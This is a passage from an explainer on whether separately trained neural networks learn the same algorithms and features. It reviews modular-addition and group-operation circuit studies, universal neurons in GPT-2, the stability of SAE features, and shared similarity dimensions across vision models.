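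5. **Check that the method can find a match.** It should recognise a network and a copy of it with the neurons reordered as the same. A second method should also give a similar answer.
6. **Report the size of the agreement.** Give the raw score, the baseline and a realistic ceiling, such as the score for two networks of the same type, and show how the result changes with more inputs.

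## Do small networks trained on the same arithmetic learn the same algorithm?

The most thorough tests of universality use tasks small enough that researchers can analyse the whole network. A common one is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number n. Adding hours on a clock is the case n = 12. With n = 7, or "mod 7", 3 + 6 = 2, because 9 leaves a remainder of 2. The network receives a and b, scores every possible answer c, and picks the one with the highest score. There are only n² possible pairs of inputs, so researchers can test them all, and they know the mathematics well enough to have a fair chance of recognising the network's method.

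Networks often learn such tasks by "grokking". They first memorise the training examples, then much later, quite abruptly, start to get unseen sums right. Researchers compare networks after this change, because a network that has only memorised has no general method to compare.

### Adding angles

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart a small transformer that had learned addition mod 113, and found that it used trigonometry. As Chughtai and colleagues describe it, the method has three steps:

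1. Turn each number into an angle. The number a becomes 2πfa/n, where the frequency f is a whole number, and the network stores the angle's cosine and sine.
2. Combine these into the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b. This takes multiplication, since cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y.
3. Score each answer c by cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the last step to setting a clock hand at a + b and winding it back by c. If the hand stops at zero, c is the right answer.

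Networks usually do this at several frequencies and add up the scores. For 3 + 6 mod 7, these are the scores in a network that uses only f = 1 and in another that uses f = 2 and f = 3:

| Answer c | Network with f = 1 | Network with f = 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.28 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −1.12 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.40 |
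| 6 | −0.90 | 0.40 |

The network with f = 1 gives the right answer a score of 1 and the best wrong answers a score of 0.62. The other network's scores are 2 and 0.40. Like the two clock networks described earlier, these networks get the right answer using the same algorithm but share no features.

Both networks are possible in practice. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that for any odd prime n, a wide enough ReLU network can add correctly using any chosen non-zero frequencies. Extra frequencies do help, though. A network with all three would give the right answer a score of 3 and every wrong answer a score of −0.5.

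### Matrices instead of angles

Chughtai and colleagues extended this method from modular addition to every finite group. Their main example was S5, the group of all 120 reorderings of five objects, where the task is to combine two reorderings into one.

The extension replaces angles with matrices. A representation gives each element of the group a matrix, in such a way that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined element. In the simplest useful representation of S5, the sign representation, the matrices are single numbers: 1 for a reordering that takes an even number of swaps and −1 for one that takes an odd number. The standard representation uses 4-by-4 matrices. The general algorithm is then:

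1. Look up the matrices for a and b.
2. Multiply them, which gives the matrix for the combined element ab.
3. For each candidate c, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes c, and add up the numbers on the diagonal. This sum, the trace, is largest when the product is the identity matrix, as it is when c = ab.

In modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n), so each frequency corresponds to one representation. Some representations can't identify the correct answer on their own. The sign representation, for example, gives half of the 120 candidates the same top score.

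The S5 network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely had 128 neurons. Seven handled the sign representation, 119 handled the standard representation and two never fired. Traces from these two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores, and discarding the rest did not hurt its performance. When the researchers removed the product of the standard matrices from the neurons' activations, the network's error rose from almost nothing to 7.55, worse than the 4.8 expected from guessing.

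However, the product explained only 11% of the variation in the standard neurons, while the separate matrices for a and b explained 77%. Removing the separate matrices didn't change the error, so the researchers concluded that the network used only the product. But they didn't work out how the ReLUs performed the multiplication, and other researchers later challenged this part of the account.

The seven groups in their wider test were addition mod 113 and mod 118, the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, all reorderings of five and of six objects, and the even reorderings of five objects. The same three steps fitted all 56 networks, both ordinary ones and transformers.

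The networks did not all learn the same representations. Across 50 random seeds on S5, they most often learned the sign and standard representations, but some learned others, and some learned more than two. One of the six available representations never appeared. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than ordinary networks, despite having more parameters.

Chughtai and colleagues read this as evidence for weak universality, because one family of circuits described every network, but against strong universality, because the members of the family that a network learned varied with the seed.

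Different seeds don't always lead to different features. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports a network with 512 neurons that learned addition mod 23 and used all 11 available frequencies. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) likewise found neurons spread almost evenly over every frequency. If every network learns every frequency, the set of learned frequencies can't vary between seeds. How much the features vary therefore depends partly on how many of them a network keeps.

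### Cosets instead of matrices

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiments on S5 and S6 with the same architecture and reached a different conclusion. They argued that the networks sort reorderings into cosets, and they found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in the trivial case of the sign representation.

A coset is one of the equal-sized sets into which a subgroup divides a group. For example, the even reorderings are a subgroup of S5 and divide it into two cosets, even and odd. Combining two reorderings gives an odd one if exactly one of the two is odd, as when adding whole numbers.

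One of the networks' sign neurons works as follows. It receives 1 if the left input is even and −1 if it is odd. From the right input it receives the opposite, −1 for even and 1 for odd. It adds the two and applies the ReLU:

| Left input | Right input | Sum | After the ReLU | Combined reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | 0 | 0 | Even |
| Odd | Odd | 0 | 0 | Even |
| Even | Odd | 2 | 2 | Odd |
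| Odd | Even | −2 | 0 | Odd |

If the neuron fires, the combined reordering must be odd. If it does not fire, the result is even in two of the three cases. The network can detect the remaining case with a second neuron that has all the signs reversed, which fires for odd-even and not for even-odd.

The same method works for the position of a single object. Suppose the network must detect whether the object that starts in place 5 ends up in place 1. The first reordering moves it to some place k, and the second fills place 1 from some place m. The object ends up in place 1 only if k = m. In Stander and colleagues' example, a neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 depending on k, and 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on m, so the two inputs cancel exactly when k = m. The ReLU also outputs zero when the sum is negative, so a neuron with the signs reversed is again needed to detect those cases. There are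 25 pairs of starting and finishing places, and knowing which pairs occur identifies the reordering.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6. More than 99% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than they did overall, and most were nearly constant within them. Removing every neuron that didn't fit this pattern left the accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks. They also replaced the ReLU with the absolute value, which responds equally to positive and negative sums. This should help if the neurons test whether two inputs cancel, and the error fell from about 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻¹². They point out that the matrix account gives no reason to expect this improvement.

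The two accounts can nevertheless predict the same scores. In the standard representation of S5, the trace of a matrix equals the number of objects that stay in place, minus 1, so the score for a candidate c is the number of objects that ab and c put in the same place, minus 1. The right answer scores 4 and any answer one swap away scores 2, whether the network multiplies matrices or counts matching places. The network's scores, which Chughtai and colleagues used as part of their evidence, therefore can't show which account is right.

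### Turning explanations into proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argued that each side had found part of the structure. In their account, the network learns a small set of vectors that the matrices of a representation permute. For the standard representation of S5, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each object that S5 permutes. A set of weights built from such vectors belongs to a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, and is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had observed. Wu and colleagues proved that the weights linking one input to a neuron have both properties exactly when they have this structure.

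They tested the explanations with an unusually strict method. They reasoned that someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. They wrote programs that take a network's weights and a proposed explanation and return a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Each program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, measures how far the real network could deviate from it, and counts the inputs on which the deviation is too small to change the answer. If the explanation is wrong, the guaranteed minimum still holds but is too low to be useful.

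For 100 networks trained on S5, testing every input took an average of 2.2 seconds and showed that the networks were essentially perfect. A proof based on the new explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but it guaranteed nothing for most of the others. A proof based on the coset explanation alone could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network. Wu and colleagues caution that this result doesn't refute the coset explanation, since their way of turning it into a proof may have been too pessimistic.

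They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network they knew could not be using the coset method, and got qualitatively the same results. Passing those tests is therefore weak evidence that a network uses cosets.

When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks without a good guarantee, they found that many departed from the explanation, for instance by leaving out some of the pairs of vectors it requires. These networks had the same architecture and task as the rest but different random starting weights. Every network had neurons with the two properties, but the neurons did not always work together in the same way. This is evidence against strong universality for circuits. The missing guarantees also mean that nobody has verified the shared algorithm in about half of the networks.

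Wu and colleagues explained why networks learn the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size, which Chughtai and colleagues couldn't explain. A complete circuit for the standard representation needs 5² = 25 neurons, but one for the other needs 10² = 100, because its smallest set has ten vectors. Across the representations of S5, circuits that need fewer neurons appear in more seeds. Chance still decides what a particular network learns, but a researcher could predict which representations will appear most often.

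Later work also supports the matrix account. In *Learning Words in Groups*, Shutman, Louidor and Tessler (2025) studied a variant in which pairs of neurons multiply their activations. It often learned to multiply matrices with as few multiplications as possible, as in Strassen's algorithm. In ordinary networks the neurons also divide up by representation. But the variant has multiplication built in, so its behavior doesn't show that ReLU networks multiply matrices.

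### Clocks and pizzas

Researchers also disagree about modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition mod 59. Some had ordinary attention, which can multiply quantities that depend on the inputs a and b, and others had constant attention, which can only average the two inputs. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the ordinary transformer used Nanda's method, which they call the Clock, while the one with constant attention used a different method.

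The other method, called the Pizza, also places a and b on a circle, but then takes their midpoint. On a clock face, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 11 and 5 all add up to 4, and their midpoints all lie on the line from the centre to 2 o'clock. Each total has its own line, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on. This requires an absolute value instead of a product, and ReLUs compute absolute values easily.

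The Pizza has a blind spot. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the clock face, and so are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, where all the lines cross. In general, the Clock's score shrinks by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are:

|cos(πf(a − b)/n)| · cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n)

For 3 + 6 mod 7 with f = 1, the factor is 0.22, which lowers the right answer's score from 1 to 0.22 and the best wrong answers' scores from 0.62 to 0.14. The factor is 0.90 for f = 2 and 0.62 for f = 3, so a network can use other frequencies to compensate for a weak one.

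Zhong and colleagues found these signs in the transformer with constant attention. When they kept a single circle from its stored numbers, accuracy was 32.8%, and fell to zero at particular gaps between a and b. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4%. For single circles, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. In the transformer with ordinary attention, accuracy with one circle did not depend on the gap. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and a few used methods without circles.

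*On the geometry and topology of representations* disputes the contrast. Its argument starts from the neurons in the first layer after attention, which mostly compute

cos(2πfa/n + φ) + cos(2πfb/n + ψ)

where φ and ψ shift the two waves. If the shifts are equal in every neuron of a given frequency, these neurons together record only the sum of the two points on the circle, which is the Pizza's midpoint apart from scale. They form a filled disc. If the shifts are independent, the neurons keep both points, and the possible pairs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. In neither case do they form the Clock's single circle for a + b.

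In hundreds of trained networks, both kinds of transformer had nearly equal shifts. Even in a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a Clock, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation in one group of neurons, as they would for a disc. The torus appeared only in networks that received a and b through separate inputs. The paper concludes that the Clock is possible but doesn't arise naturally, and that the disc is just a flattened torus.

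This is good evidence that the two kinds of transformer are much more alike than Zhong and colleagues thought, but it doesn't show that they are identical. The paper also recalculated the two measures that Zhong and colleagues used to tell Clocks from Pizzas. The networks overlapped on both, but the paper's tables rate the gap between the two kinds as very strong on one of them, which compares how the scores respond to small changes in a and in b. "Clock" and "Pizza" may be better names for the ends of a range than for two separate algorithms.

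### One template for all of them

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proposed a single template for Clocks, Pizzas and coset circuits. It builds on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a problem with remainders into smaller ones. Suppose an answer mod 12 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The first condition allows 2, 5, 8 and 11, and the second allows 1, 5 and 9, so the answer must be 5. Each list is a coset, so the theorem finds the answer by intersecting cosets.

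A prime such as 59 or 7 has no smaller factors, so the theorem can't split it up. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduce approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on a circle. The order of the numbers round the circle depends on the frequency. Mod 7, it is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3 for f = 2 and 0, 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2 for f = 3. In the earlier example, the f = 2 score for 3 + 6 is positive only for 5, 2 and 6, which are neighbours in the first order. The f = 3 score is positive only for 4, 2 and 0, which are neighbours in the second, since the order wraps around. The only number in both sets is 2, the right answer.

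According to the template, a network picks some frequencies at random, uses neurons at each frequency to detect approximate cosets that contain the answer, and combines them. The template does not specify how the neurons detect these cosets, so Clocks and Pizzas can both fit it.

McCracken and colleagues also calculated how many frequencies a network should need. Suppose it draws m frequencies at random, and we want a probability of at least ρ that the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm. It is enough that

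m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For a 90% chance and δ = 0.1, this gives five frequencies for n = 59 and only nine for n = 5,900, because the number grows with the logarithm of n.

The number of frequencies learned fitted a logarithmic curve in n very well for both kinds of transformer and for ordinary networks, over a wide range of n that included primes and powers of 2. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding (a learned table of vectors for the inputs) are the exception, and learn all of the roughly n/2 frequencies. Adding an embedding or another layer reduces the number to a few, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. This difference probably explains why studies of similar networks have disagreed about how many frequencies they use.

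### Discovery or coarser description?

A vague enough description fits any two methods, so the template is only interesting if it rules something out. Parts of this work clearly do. First-layer neurons could have followed many patterns, but a single wave for each input fitted them well across architectures, depths and training settings. When the researchers replaced the neurons with the fitted waves, the networks kept their accuracy over a large range of settings. The number of frequencies could also have grown in proportion to n, as it does in the simplest networks, but it did not.

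The connection to the Chinese Remainder Theorem is weaker. When a neuron follows a wave, the inputs for which the wave is positive are neighbours on a circle, so approximate cosets follow almost automatically. The calculation of how many frequencies a network needs assumes only that its scores are sums of cosines, as in Nanda's original account, so the logarithmic growth supports that account and the new one equally.

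McCracken and colleagues say they first expected networks to use the exact theorem when n has factors, and early results looked promising. But the networks typically learned one frequency that divided n along with several that didn't, and the neurons behaved much alike either way. The researchers arrived at their template by loosening the idea of a coset to cover both cases. This was reasonable, but because they widened the concept to fit the data, it needs testing on new data. Networks trained with n = 66 preferred frequencies that give exact cosets, which favours their approach because a plain sum of cosines wouldn't obviously predict that preference.

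The template is also less informative than the accounts it replaces. A Pizza network with one circle makes mistakes on opposite numbers and a Clock network doesn't, but both fit the template equally well. A researcher who wants to know which sums a network will get wrong still needs the detailed account. McCracken and colleagues reasonably compare their template to a search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures. The template describes a shared algorithm at a high level, which supports weak universality but doesn't weaken the evidence against strong universality.

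McCracken and colleagues tested only modular addition, so their extension to reorderings is mostly conjecture. They rely on Stander and colleagues' coset circuits for S5 and S6, and propose that networks trained on any group will use approximate cosets. They also treat Stander and colleagues' work as a refutation of the matrix account, although Wu and colleagues had already found that each account captured part of the same structure.

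### One algorithm, many circuits

Nearly all of these networks were trained with similar methods, which may have made them alike. To vary the method, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on addition mod 31 with different optimisers and different ways of calculating how each neuron should change. Some methods produced networks that memorised the training sums and got almost none of the others right. The thirteen methods that led to grokking all produced the trigonometric algorithm, and none produced the Pizza.

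The circuits, however, differed greatly in size. With the usual training method, about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first layer effectively took part. When the researchers gave every neuron a learning signal of the same strength, the number rose to 254. Networks with the larger circuits were more robust when the researchers deleted neurons at random. Those with the smaller circuits learned subtraction faster, in 640 passes through the training data instead of 1,540, largely because they had spare neurons.

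This is strong evidence that the algorithm doesn't depend on one particular training method, but the trigonometric formula explained only between 42% and 90% of the variation in the networks' scores. The part it explained was enough to get every unseen sum right in the two kinds of network where the researchers checked. Much of the rest is unaccounted for, and it differed a good deal from seed to seed, so it probably isn't another shared algorithm. The absence of Pizzas may also be due more to the architecture than to training. These networks received a and b through separate inputs, and *On the geometry and topology of representations* had found that such networks look like Clocks on Zhong and colleagues' measures.

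### From toy tasks to large models

Modular addition may exaggerate how much networks differ. When n is prime, all frequencies are equivalent in this task. Multiplying every number by 3 keeps all the correct sums correct but turns the angles for one frequency into the angles for another. No frequency can therefore be better than the rest, except through the accident of which sums are in the training set, so which ones a network learns depends on its random starting weights. Photographs and text probably contain few features that are exactly interchangeable in this way. S5 has no such symmetry between its representations, and networks trained on it from different seeds learned some representations clearly more often than others.

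In other ways, toy tasks may exaggerate agreement. Each network learns one task with an exact rule, and researchers usually train it until it is almost perfect. A large language model learns arithmetic alongside everything else in its training data. It might combine a general method with memorised sums and rough estimates, in proportions that vary between models. Its training may also not favour a method that suits a fixed n.

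These experiments are stronger evidence against strong universality than for weak universality. The different representations that Chughtai and colleagues found are enough to refute the strong claim. But finding one family of solutions in small networks doesn't establish that large models share one, or even that they do arithmetic in a similar way. Chughtai and colleagues left tests of larger models on practical tasks to future work.

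Sager and colleagues tested one of their findings in a language model with 30 million parameters. As in the small networks, the training method determined how many neurons went nearly unused. The share was 24% with one common form of weight decay and 1.3% after they balanced the decay for each neuron. That finding is about the size of circuits, and modular addition was the only task for which they checked which algorithm a network had learned.

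## Do the same features appear in separately trained networks?

Researchers can't list every feature of a language model or a large image classifier, though they nearly can for a network that adds numbers, so they have to choose what to compare. Most studies have compared single neurons, SAE entries or dimensions of similarity between pictures, and how much agreement they found depends heavily on that choice.

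### Single neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for matching neurons in five copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The copies differed only in their random seed. The researchers ran 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through all five. For each neuron in the first copy, they found the neuron in each other copy whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

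As a baseline, they repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer. This keeps most of the layer's information but destroys the individual neurons. A neuron's score is the average, over the four other copies, of

(best correlation with a real neuron) − (best correlation with a random mixture)

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its score was above 0.5. A neuron with average best correlations of 0.8 and 0.2 would score 0.6 and pass, while one with 0.7 and 0.25 would score 0.45 and narrowly fail. They acknowledge that no threshold is clearly right.

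In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) counted as universal. The share was also 1.3% in a small Pythia model, but 4.2% in a smaller GPT-2. Larger models may have a lower share of universal neurons, but three models aren't enough to establish that.

Most of the universal neurons were easy to interpret. The most common kind responded to a particular word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, the researchers found a neuron that responded most strongly to the letter itself and less strongly to words beginning with it. Other neurons responded to a comma in the previous token, to the position in the text, to plurals, or to topics such as places in Canada. Many had near duplicates in the same network.

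The weights also showed what some neurons do to the output. Prediction neurons make a group of tokens more likely, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and suppression neurons make a group less likely. One neuron in the last layer made the model less certain about the next token while hardly changing which tokens it ranked highest. Others effectively switched off an attention head by making it attend to the start of the text, where it gets almost no information.

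In all five copies, prediction neurons became more common from about halfway through the network, but suppression neurons outnumbered them at the very end. Five larger Pythia models had a similar pattern. So networks with few matching neurons can still have the same kinds of neurons at similar depths.

Changing only the seed should make matches as easy to find as possible, so the low percentages are strong evidence that most individual neurons don't recur. They are much weaker evidence about features, because two networks could spread the same feature over different groups of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does. The result also suggests that GPT-2 doesn't meet the conditions of Yamins and Nayebi's theorem, under which hard tasks force many neurons to match.

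*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked universal neurons through the training of five GPT-2 models. They appeared early and became more numerous, and more than 80% of them were still universal at later stages. Disabling them significantly increased the model's error. They are therefore unlikely to be accidental matches, but this doesn't show that they matter because they are universal, since they usually have large weights and disabling neurons with large weights tends to do more damage.

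### The layout of SAE features

SAE entries should be easier to compare than neurons, because SAEs are meant to separate features that share neurons. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries from related language models, such as two sizes of Gemma 2. They expected the models to differ in many individual features, but to arrange the features they share in similar ways relative to one another, even if one model's whole arrangement is rotated compared with the other's.

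Their method has three steps:

1. Run the same text through both models, and pair each entry in one dictionary with the entry in the other whose activations correlate with it best.
2. Discard pairs that respond mainly to things like punctuation and spaces, pairs whose strongest tokens have no word in common, and pairs in which several entries have the same partner.
3. Compare the layout of the remaining directions.

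Two measures were used to compare the layout of features across models. SVCCA looks for linear transformations that align the two sets of directions, so two layouts can match even if one is a stretched version of the other. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which is stricter, lists the distances between all pairs of features in each model and checks whether the pairs fall in a similar order in both lists.

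The SVCCA score between one layer of the Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights and one layer of the model with 9 billion was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the researchers paired the same features at random. The RSA score was only 0.195, though random pairs scored below 0.001. The two layouts are clearly related, but much less alike under RSA, which compares distances. Gröger and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared vision models with language models, whose representations matched more closely in which items were neighbours than in the distances between items.

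These scores cover only a minority of features. The second step typically kept about 20% of the pairs, and only 7% for two Llama models, which had an SVCCA score of 0.3. Filtering was reasonable because wrong pairings can hide real agreement, and Lan and colleagues report that the punctuation-like pairs had greatly reduced the scores. But the filter keeps pairs that respond to the same words, which probably agree more than the others. The comparison with random pairings shows that the result isn't due to chance, but it doesn't correct for this selection.

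Some groups of features matched better than others. For 24 features related to emotions in two Pythia models, the SVCCA score was 0.83, compared with 0.15 for random pairs. Features for countries also matched well in Pythia, but in two Gemma models they scored 0.39, compared with 0.17 for random pairs, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Lan and colleagues call the features "weakly universal" and note that many are specific to one SAE. Those features may still exist in other networks, because even SAEs trained on the same network can learn different features.

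### Two dictionaries for one network

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of the same Pythia model. Both SAEs had 32,768 entries and received the same data in the same order. They differed only in the seed that set their starting weights.

Each SAE entry has two vectors: one determines when the entry is active, and the other is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose found the best one-to-one matching for each kind of vector, and counted an entry as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the entries were shared. The figure was 30% for an SAE with 131,000 entries on a layer of Llama 3 8B, a larger model.

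The share of unmatched entries fell only slowly as more SAEs were added to the comparison. With nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the entries in each still had no match in any of the other eight. Many unmatched entries had good explanations of what they responded to. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the most similar entry in another SAE responded to fragments of words, often in foreign languages. A researcher with only the second SAE might have concluded that the network had no feature for such citations.

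This makes it hard to compare networks with a single SAE each. If a researcher trained two SAEs with different seeds, one on each of two identical networks, 42% of the entries would match on these figures, and she might conclude that most features aren't universal. A 35% match rate between two different networks would be 83% of the rate for identical ones. A cross-network match rate should therefore be compared with the rate between several SAEs trained on the same network, which serves as a ceiling.

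The type of SAE matters too. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the seed. For each entry in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had an entry pointing in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of at least 0.7. They called entries stable if they recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if they recurred in at most 5%. The main experiment used TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the most active entries and set the rest to zero. They also tested other types on the same layer:

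| Type of SAE | Average active entries | Variation explained | Stable entries | Unstable entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on total activation | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each entry) | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

The network was the same in every row, so the differences are entirely due to the tool used to extract the features. TopK SAEs give more accurate reconstructions but less repeatable dictionaries. With longer training, the share of unstable entries in TopK SAEs fell, then levelled off at about 8%.

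### Different entries, same subspace

An unstable entry could be noise, or it could be one of several ways to describe something real in the network. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation by comparing subspaces. A subspace is everything that a set of directions can produce in combination, such as a plane in three-dimensional space.

Suppose part of a layer's activity lies in a plane. One SAE might describe it with three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can produce every point in the plane, even though SAEs can only add directions, not subtract them. But each direction in one set is 60 degrees from the nearest directions in the other, which gives a cosine of 0.5. By the 0.7 rule, the two SAEs have no entries in common, although they describe the same plane.

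Gerasimov and colleagues produced this effect in artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. They placed 20 of the features in a single plane and gave the others unrelated directions. The SAEs recovered the 80 unrelated features almost perfectly with every seed, but entries for the 20 in the plane recurred only about 25% of the time.

In GPT-2, the unstable entries also occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, roughly 60% of those available compared with 80%. The main directions of the unstable entries in one SAE accounted for the unstable entries in other SAEs nearly as well as for its own. This is not decisive on its own, because a subspace with 60% of the dimensions would contain a large part of any random direction. The researchers got better evidence by training a simple classifier to recognise unstable entries from their directions. It worked almost as well on a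 new SAE as on the one it had learned from, so the unstable entries come from a recognisable region of the space.

The artificial data show that a shared subspace can make entries unstable, but Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains every unstable entry in GPT-2. Some unstable entries are also fairly unimportant. Removing them harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Explanations of unstable entries more often mentioned fragments of words, while those of stable entries more often mentioned phrases.

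SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had far fewer stable entries. Many entries still had convincing explanations, as in Heap and colleagues' experiments, so it is useful to check stability as well as explanations.

None of this establishes that the same subspaces recur in different networks, because all 96 SAEs decomposed the same activations. To test that, researchers would need to train several SAEs on each of several networks. Differences between SAEs trained on the same network would measure how unreliable SAEs are, and only differences between networks beyond that level would be evidence against universality. Researchers could also compare only the stable entries, or compare whole subspaces after allowing for rotation.

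*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead trains one SAE on several networks at once. The networks share a single list of entries, but each has its own directions for turning those entries back into activations, so there are no separate dictionaries to match. However, training favors entries that help reconstruct every network's activations, so the method builds in the correspondence that a test of universality is supposed to discover. A shared entry is better evidence of universality if it responds to the same inputs when the SAE receives each network's activations separately, and if untrained networks don't produce equally good shared entries.

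### Dimensions of similarity in 162 vision models

In the broadest comparison, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Roth and colleagues compared which pictures each network treats as similar, rather than matching directions inside the networks. They used 162 vision models, including 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers, and 22,248 photographs of objects, 12 in each of 1,854 categories.

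For each model, they took the activations in the layer before the output and calculated the similarity of every pair of pictures. They then broke these similarities down into 50 dimensions. Each picture has a weight on each dimension, and the similarity of pictures i and j is approximately

wᵢ₁wⱼ₁ + wᵢ₂wⱼ₂ + … + wᵢ₅₀wⱼ₅₀

No weight can be negative. If two pictures have weights of 0.8 and 0.5 on a dimension for food, that dimension adds 0.4 to their similarity. Every model's dimensions are lists of weights for the same pictures, so researchers can compare them directly. These dimensions aren't quite features in the sense used so far, because they describe relationships between pictures rather than directions in a layer.

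The 162 models have 8,100 dimensions in total. Mahner and colleagues matched the dimensions of each pair of models one to one and measured each match by its squared cosine. They corrected for chance by shuffling the pictures. A dimension's universality score is its average match across the other 161 models.

The scores ranged from almost zero to 0.54. A score of 0.54 could mean that about half of the other models have a near-perfect counterpart, or that all of them have a moderately good one. For comparison, repeating the breakdown of a single model from different random starts gave a median agreement of 0.84. This ceiling is generous because the model stayed the same. Retraining it with a new seed would probably lower agreement, which would put 0.54 closer to the maximum.

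Most dimensions scored far below 0.54, and the average was 0.196. The scores form a continuous range, with no clear division between universal and model-specific dimensions, and most models had dimensions near both ends. When the researchers repeated the analysis on earlier layers, average scores were higher, at 0.377 near the input. Li and colleagues had also found better matches in early layers. However, scores at different depths aren't strictly comparable, because each depth has its own set of dimensions to match.

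Some of the disagreement could again come from the tool. For some dimensions, agreement between repeated breakdowns of the same model was as low as 0.23, so a low universality score for those dimensions is weak evidence about the network. One-to-one matching can also miss agreement if one model has a single dimension for food and another has separate ones for fruit and cooked dishes. To check this, Mahner and colleagues used regression, which can combine several dimensions to predict one. The two methods ranked the dimensions similarly, with a correlation of 0.82, so splitting probably doesn't explain most of the low scores.

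### Which models agree most?

Neither size nor accuracy predicted how universal a model's dimensions were. The correlation was 0.08 with the number of weights and −0.04 with accuracy at classifying photographs. This fits poorly with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, since Huh and colleagues had found that more capable vision models were more alike. But the two studies measured both similarity and ability differently, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

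Among 64 models trained to classify the same photographs, the type of architecture made no significant difference to universality. Training on a much larger collection of photographs also made no significant difference, though that comparison had only six models in each group. Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single factor in a model's design or training explains universality.

That conclusion is reasonable for the whole set, but it doesn't rule out an effect of training. Among networks with the same architecture and images but different tasks, the type of task accounted for about 60% of the differences in universality. Networks that recognised objects or scenes scored higher than those that did simpler image processing, such as noise removal. In another group, a network trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored just over 0.10. Several of the other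 comparisons involved ten models or fewer and could easily have missed a real effect.

Untrained networks provide the most informative control:

| Dimensions from | Compared with | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models | Other trained models | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks | Trained models | 0.047 |
| Untrained networks | Other untrained networks | 0.223 |
| Raw pixels | Trained models | 0.031 |
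| Random noise | Trained models | 0.030 |

Untrained networks shared dimensions with each other about as much as trained networks did, but their dimensions hardly matched those of the trained networks at all. Training therefore seems to replace one set of shared dimensions with another. The dimensions that trained networks share don't come simply from their architecture or from the pictures.

The universal dimensions also fit biological data better. Models with more universal dimensions better predicted activity in two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a brain area that helps to recognise objects (the correlation was 0.74). They also better predicted which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out (0.76). The more universal half of each model's dimensions, used alone, matched the human answer 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing.

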